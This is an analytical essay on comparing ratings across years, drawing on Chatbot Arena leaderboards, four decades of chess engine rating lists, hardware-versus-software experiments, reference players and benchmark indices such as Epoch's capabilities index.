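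Vicuna's rating fell within its first month, from 1083 in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) to 1054 in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023).

| Date of Vicuna's rating | Vicuna | Gap to Gemini's 1527 | Gemini's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 May 2023 | 1169 | 358 | 89% |
| 10 May 2023 | 1083 | 444 | 93% |
| 25 May 2023 | 1054 | 473 | 94% |

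GPT-4 and three other models had joined the list by 10 May, and the open models' ratings fell, mostly because the list's average is fixed. The thirteen ratings on the new list average 1,000, as the nine on the first list did, so adding strong models lowered the others' ratings. The original nine's average fell 71 points to 928, which accounts for most of Vicuna's 86-point drop. New votes account for the rest. LMSYS instead attributed the fall in the open models' ratings to their many losses against the new proprietary models.

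Much else changed between the first list and the one that Gemini led:

| | First list, May 2023 | List of 22 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 9 | 427 |
| Votes | about 4,700 | 9,241,799 |
| Calculation | Elo updating | Bradley-Terry fit |
| Length and formatting | no adjustment | adjustment by default |
| Leader's thinking setting | none | "High" |

LMSYS (2024) first offered the adjustment for length and formatting as an extra view of the list, so no rating from 2023 includes it. In the first week, Chiang and colleagues favoured pairings they expected to be strong, then switched to choosing models at random. The voters and their prompts also changed.

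Another estimate suggests that 358 points is too few. In the single calculation by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, the typical model had gained 245 points by August 2024. If the leaders gained as much, only 113 points would remain for the next 27 months.

A better method is to take both ratings from the November 2026 list, where Vicuna is still in 393rd place. The gap between them would still depend almost entirely on indirect evidence. IT之家 reports 4,262 votes for Gemini 4 Carbon, an average of ten against each of the other 426 models.

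### Chains of comparisons

A rating gap across many years is usually the sum of smaller gaps. Suppose a program goes through ten new versions, and each scores 70% against the one before. Each version gains about 147 points, for a total of 1,472, which gives the newest version an expected score of 99.98% against the original.

Almost no direct match would be long enough to check this. The original should score about one point in 4,800 games, so testers would need about 48,000 games for it to score ten points. If it actually scored one point in 1,600 games, the gap would be 190 rating points smaller, but a match of a few hundred games would probably give the same result in either case.

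Each step also adds some error. Random errors partly cancel out, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. A constant bias doesn't cancel out, so its total grows in proportion to the number of steps. The next table assumes 1,000 contests per step, no draws, and a bias of 10 points per step.

| Steps | Measured gain | Typical random error | Error from the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
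| 1 | 147 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 589 | 24 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,472 | 38 | 100 |
| 40 | 5,888 | 76 | 400 |

The bias is smaller than the typical random error after one step but five times as large after forty. Running four times as many contests would halve the random error but leave the bias unchanged. A published margin of error covers only the random error.

Developers of the chess engine Stockfish test new versions against old ones, and in their results Stockfish 13 is 631 points above Stockfish 3. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a forum post from 2021, compares this with the 379-point gap on CCRL's list for fast games, where both versions also play many other engines. The developers' gap is therefore larger by about 25 points for each of the ten versions. Some of this difference probably comes from habits the versions share, as with related chatbots, and some from the developers'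 choice of openings and time limits.

A chain of matches linking two periods is more reliable if it has few steps and includes unrelated players. Matches between engines released up to ten years apart can replace several short steps with one longer step, as long as the weaker engine still scores some points.

### Forty years of chess engines

SSDF's list, which ran from 1984 to the end of 2023, is the longest such record for chess engines. The next table shows some of its year-end leaders.

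| Year | Leader | Rating | Average gain per year since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | 2306 | 61 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | 2808 | 50 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | 64 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 303 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 | 1 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 47 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.26.3 | 3586 | 4 |

From 1984 to 2020, the leader's rating rose by 1,942 points, or 54 a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in this series up to 2018, measuring each in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none worth more than ten years. The largest, in 2008, was worth about four. The leader's rating had been rising by about 57 points a year until then, so the 303-point gain in 2008 was a little over five years of progress in a single year, about four more than expected.

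Part of that jump came from new computers. In 2008, SSDF moved to machines with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, notes that the average program on the list gained 120 points with the change. But two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, also show a large jump when Rybka 3 appeared, and neither had changed its hardware. Subtracting the 120 points leaves about 180 for the new program, which is still equal to three years of ordinary progress.

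Ratings appeared to stagnate in the years after the jump, and some fell. Deep Rybka 3 led with 3238 points in 2008 and 3227 in 2010, and Deep Rybka 4 led with 3216 in 2011. Grace points out that the best available strength can't actually decline, because the older programs still exist. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on CEGT's list dropped by around 200 points, which Grace attributes to a change of method. Comparing that list's ratings from 2011 and 2012 would therefore make chess engines appear to have become much worse.

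The series also shows when computers overtook people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts this in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 had 2902 points on SSDF's list and the top human, Garry Kasparov, had 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match win doesn't establish a higher rating. By this estimate, engines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. The starting point is less certain because it comes from an unsourced graph that puts a 1957 program at about 800 points.

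The 2006 date also assumes that SSDF's ratings were at the same level as human ratings. If they were 100 points too low, the crossover happened in 2002, when the leader had 2759, and if they were 100 points too high, it happened in 2008. An error of that size is plausible, because SSDF lowered its whole list by 100 points in 2000 to correct a similar mismatch.

Those corrections make it risky to combine ratings from different editions. In SSDF's December 1996 list, the engine Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415 on a Pentium 90. The series of year-end leaders lists Rebel 8, the successor to Rebel 6, as the leader for 1996, but with a rating of only 2337 on the same type of computer. The series probably also applies the cut made in 2000 to earlier years.

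Our World in Data's chart *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) joins two sources. For 1985 to 2019, its compilers read the ratings by hand from a Chess.com video that used SSDF's data, because they couldn't find the data in any other format. For later years they used archived SSDF lists. Because both sources use SSDF data, joining them is safer than joining unrelated lists. But if a chart used uncorrected ratings before 2000 and corrected ones afterwards, it would understate the gain by 100 points, almost two years of progress.

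### Hardware, software and thinking time

SSDF's top-rated entry in 1984 ran on a 4 MHz processor, and its top-rated entry in 2023 used a modern graphics card. The series of top ratings therefore measures the combined progress of programs and computers.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to separate the effect of computing power from that of other causes, using records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, and the computing power the programs used rose by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms.

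This probably overstates hardware's contribution. Programs improved over the same decades as computers became faster, so a line fitted through the history can't separate the two effects. At 242 points per tenfold increase, growth of 38% a year accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year, even if better software produced some of those 34.

An experiment can separate the causes by running old and new engines on both old and new hardware. In the 2021 post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing version of this test. Both engines have to be tested on both kinds of hardware because programmers write engines for the computers of their time. A new engine may lose the advantages of its design on a slow computer, and an old engine may be unable to make good use of a fast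 one.

Testers can imitate an old, slow processor on a modern computer by giving the engine less time to think. In 2.25 seconds, an engine on a machine ten times as fast can examine about as many positions as it could in 22.5 seconds on the old one. Shortening the time doesn't imitate the smaller memory of old machines.

*Measuring hardware overhang* used this method in 2020 to estimate that Stockfish 8, released in 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop PC with a 100 MHz processor. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, replaced general measures of processor speed with Stockfish's actual speed on old machines and moved the date to 1997. Ordinary PC engines didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software made up for roughly ten years of hardware progress.

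*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good desktop processor became about eight times as fast over that period. Eight times the computation gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points, and it needed about 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13.

The post divides the 189-point hardware gain by the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which is 379 or 631 points, and concludes that hardware explains 30–50% of the progress. But both gaps were measured on equal hardware, so they exclude the gain from faster computers. The total gain from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 machine to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 machine would be closer to 379 + 189 = 568 points, or 820 with the larger gap. Hardware's share is then between a quarter and a third, assuming the software gap is about the same on the faster machine.

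The post also reports matches against a much older engine, Rebel 6. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in the first run, so the result gave no finite estimate of the rating gap. In a later run on rented servers, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, for an estimated gap of 941 ± 63 points. Stockfish 13 is rated 3630 on CCRL's scale, which puts Rebel at 2689 on modern hardware, 274 points above its old rating of 2415 on a Pentium 90. By this calculation, hardware accounts for 23% of the total gain over about 25 years.

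The 941 points come from games between the two engines, but the 274 come from subtracting ratings on two lists with no common reference. Lowering Rebel's old rating by 100 points, to allow for SSDF's cut in 2000, would raise hardware's contribution to 374 points, or 28% of the total. With or without that adjustment, software's share is much larger in the swap experiments than in Thompson and colleagues' analysis.

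Chatbots have a similar complication, because settings such as "High", "xHigh" and "Max" control how much a model reasons before it answers. A model at "Max" is like an engine with a longer time limit. Arena's text list of 22 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5 at "High" 1504 points, and Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 at "Max" 1502 each. If Fable 5.2 had scored 30 points more than Fable 5, readers couldn't have told from the list whether the model was better or had only reasoned for longer.

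Comparisons between lists have the same problem. In October 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to one list at "High" and to another at "Max" a day later. Labels can also change. Arena listed Gemini 4 Neon at "High" with 1518 points on 18 November and at "xHigh" with 1512 four days later. Two models labelled "High" may use different amounts of computation, even if they come from the same company. A fair test would give the old and new models the same amount.

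A record of the highest ratings also doesn't show progress in cost. If a company made last year's leading model ten times cheaper to run, the record would not change. According to IT之家, Gemini 4 Neon was rated nine points above Claude Fable 5 in text and cost 15% as much per token, though the saving per answer depends on how much each model writes while reasoning.

### What an equal gain means

A gain of 100 points always means that the new player should score 64% against the old one, but two such gains may differ in how much effort they took, how much they improved the quality of play and how useful they were.

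*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* illustrates the difference in effort. It played Stockfish 8 against copies of itself with half the computation, then repeated the test with less and less computation. The next table groups the results into three steps, each with sixteen times the computation of the one before.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain | Average gain per doubling |
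| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 899 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 403 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 97 | 24 |

A gain of 100 points takes 36% more computation in the first row of the table and about 17 times the computation in the last. The individual steps are noisy because some matches had only 100 games, and self-play probably exaggerates the rating gaps. But neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a ninefold fall in the gain per doubling of computation. Draws cause part of the fall by compressing rating differences, and another part may be that the engine has fewer mistakes left to correct.

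Gains start to shrink at different points for different engines. In the 1970s, according to Grace, Ken Thompson played versions of the chess machine Belle against each other and found that each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. Stockfish 8 was still gaining about 100 points per doubling at a rating of 3000. Another engine, Houdini 3, kept gaining more than 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, where Stockfish 8 was gaining around 20 to 30.

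Go shows a similar pattern. In the experiments Grace describes, a program in the middle of the range beat a copy of itself with half the computation about 65% of the time, a lead of about 108 points. Each further doubling of computation added fewer points.

Thompson and colleagues found a steady historical gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling. This is consistent with diminishing returns for each engine if programmers kept replacing those engines with better ones. Each engine's curve flattens, but a line through the best engine of each period can stay nearly straight. Extending that line into the future assumes that better engines will keep arriving.

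A laboratory can therefore gain a steady 50 points a year while its effort grows, or gain less each year while its effort stays constant. If it doubled its computation every year and its yearly gain fell from 100 points to 25, its progress would seem to slow even though its yearly effort was growing.

The usefulness of a rating gain depends on what people use the engine or chatbot for. A gain of 100 points might turn a chess computer that loses to its owner into a good opponent, but the same gain above 3400 makes no difference to a casual player, who loses either way. The second gain may matter more to someone who uses engines to check top-level opening analysis. Likewise, a chatbot's gain matters most when it makes the answers reliable enough for a task the user previously had to do alone.

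### Replaying old players against new ones

The most direct remedy is to have old players play new ones under the same conditions. This removes differences in hardware, time limits and level, but someone has to get the old player working. Fritz, a leading chess program of 1997, couldn't connect to modern testing software, so the experimenter used Rebel. Rebel also needed an adapter, and the experimenter had to allow it an extra second to avoid losses on time.

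When the gap in strength is too wide for a normal match, testers can slow down the stronger player until the contest is even. Rebel 6 examining 16 million positions per move was about equal to Stockfish 13 examining 20,000, so Stockfish needed about 1/800 as many positions. This gives a second measure of progress, which is how much less computation better software needs to play equally well.

The two measures can be used to compare different periods. Stockfish 3 lies between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, which makes it possible to split the 25 years in two:

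| Period | Software gain in points | Points per year | Reduction in computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 17 years, Rebel 6 to Stockfish 3 | 562 | 33 | 25 times |
| Last 8 years, Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 | 379 | 47 | 32 times |

Both measures suggest faster software progress in the later period. The split is rough because the figures for the first 17 years come from subtracting the last 8 years from the total, and the 941-point total and the 379-point gap come from different sets of games. The comparison also uses modern hardware throughout. On 1990s computers, the older engine would lose less strength to diminishing returns, and the early gain might look different.

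An old chatbot is easy to test against new ones if its weights are public. Vicuna's are, so Arena could put it back on the site and pair it with Gemini 4 Carbon. The three Vicuna ratings from May 2023 imply expected scores ranging from 89% to 94%, and about 1,000 votes would be enough to distinguish the two ends of that range. A proprietary model can be retested only if its maker still runs the same version. In either case, the result would reflect today's voters and prompts. People in 2023 might have seen a smaller difference or cared about different things.

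Keeping frozen reference players on the list takes less work than arranging special matches and still connects every period. These players are better at correcting a shift in all ratings than a change in the gaps between them. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 1274 points on 10 May to 1201 in December, when Chiang and colleagues rated it separately, and the March version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 1155 to 1106. Holding GPT-4 at 1274 would remove its 73-point drop, but GPT-3.5 Turbo would then appear to have gained 24 points, although the model had not changed. The early ratings came from few votes and a different method, which may be enough to explain the change in the gap.

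References also become less useful as the field improves, so the organisers have to keep adding newer ones. The oldest and newest references are then linked only through a chain of those in between, though that chain is well tested.

### Judging moves and rating tasks

Another remedy is to measure players against an outside standard instead of their opponents. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, rated human players by the quality of their moves, as judged by a much stronger chess engine. If the engine scores the best move in a position at 0.5 pawns and the player's move at 0.2, the player's move is 0.3 pawns worse. From many such positions, the method estimates how well a player notices small differences between moves and how consistently they avoid large mistakes.

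Regan and Haworth fitted these two quantities to games by people at different Elo levels, then looked at older games. The relationship between ratings and move quality had barely changed over about forty years, so there had been little or no rating inflation. This is strong evidence that game results alone couldn't provide, because they measure players only relative to their opponents.

The two kinds of rating still measure different things. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (Regan, 2023) explains that Sonas compares players with their contemporaries, while Regan compares their moves with the choices of today's strongest programs. Modern players know more about chess and have to prepare their openings with computers just to keep up. If everyone improves equally, move quality rises but the rating gaps stay the same. Regan's and Sonas's systems agreed closely from 1970 through the 2010s,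 but Regan found later results harder to reconcile with the original relationship between ratings and move quality.

This method would work well for the chess computers of the 1980s, because today's engines are far stronger. It can't reliably rate today's best engine, because no judge is far enough ahead of that engine. A judge may also underrate good moves that are beyond its ability to evaluate, or favour an engine that evaluates positions as it does. For most chatbot conversations, no judge is as far ahead of the chatbot as a chess engine is ahead of a beginner.

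Fixed tasks can also take the place of opponents. The Rasch model, developed for tests taken by people, gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty. On the Elo scale, it has a familiar form:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty)/400))

A solved task counts as a win for the model, and a failed one as a win for the task. *Sliding Scale Problems* (Regan, 2018) compares chess ratings with item response theory, the family of statistical methods that includes the Rasch model. The main difference is that a test-taker has no opponent, and Regan tries to remove the opponent from chess too by basing ratings on moves.

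Tasks make good reference players because they don't change. But the same gain in ability can add more or fewer solved tasks, depending on their difficulty. A 100-point gain raises the chance of solving a task from 9% to 15% if the task is 400 points above the model's initial rating, from 50% to 64% if it is equal to that rating, and from 91% to 95% if it is 400 points below.

The research group Epoch AI uses a related method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has exactly 150 points and no margin of error, which suggests it is the scale's fixed reference. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.55 in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *Models* gives the best model of September 2026 a score of 166. The top score rose by slightly more than one point a month in both periods, but GPT-5.4 Pro's margin of error is about 2.5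 points, so the two rates could differ considerably.

A gain of 8 points on the index doesn't predict a share of votes, because these are not Elo points. Scores also depend on thinking settings, which Epoch AI includes in some labels, such as GPT-5 nano at "high" and GPT-5.4 mini at "xhigh". The difference between those two scores would combine the effects of a newer model, a different size and a different setting.

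The chain problem also arises when no single benchmark can separate both older and newer models. A benchmark that separated models in 2023 may be too easy for every leading model of 2026, and one written for the latest models may have been impossible for all earlier ones. The index then connects the two periods through the models and benchmarks in between. Leaked questions can bias the results in one direction, because a model that has seen the answers appears more able and makes the task look easier than it is.
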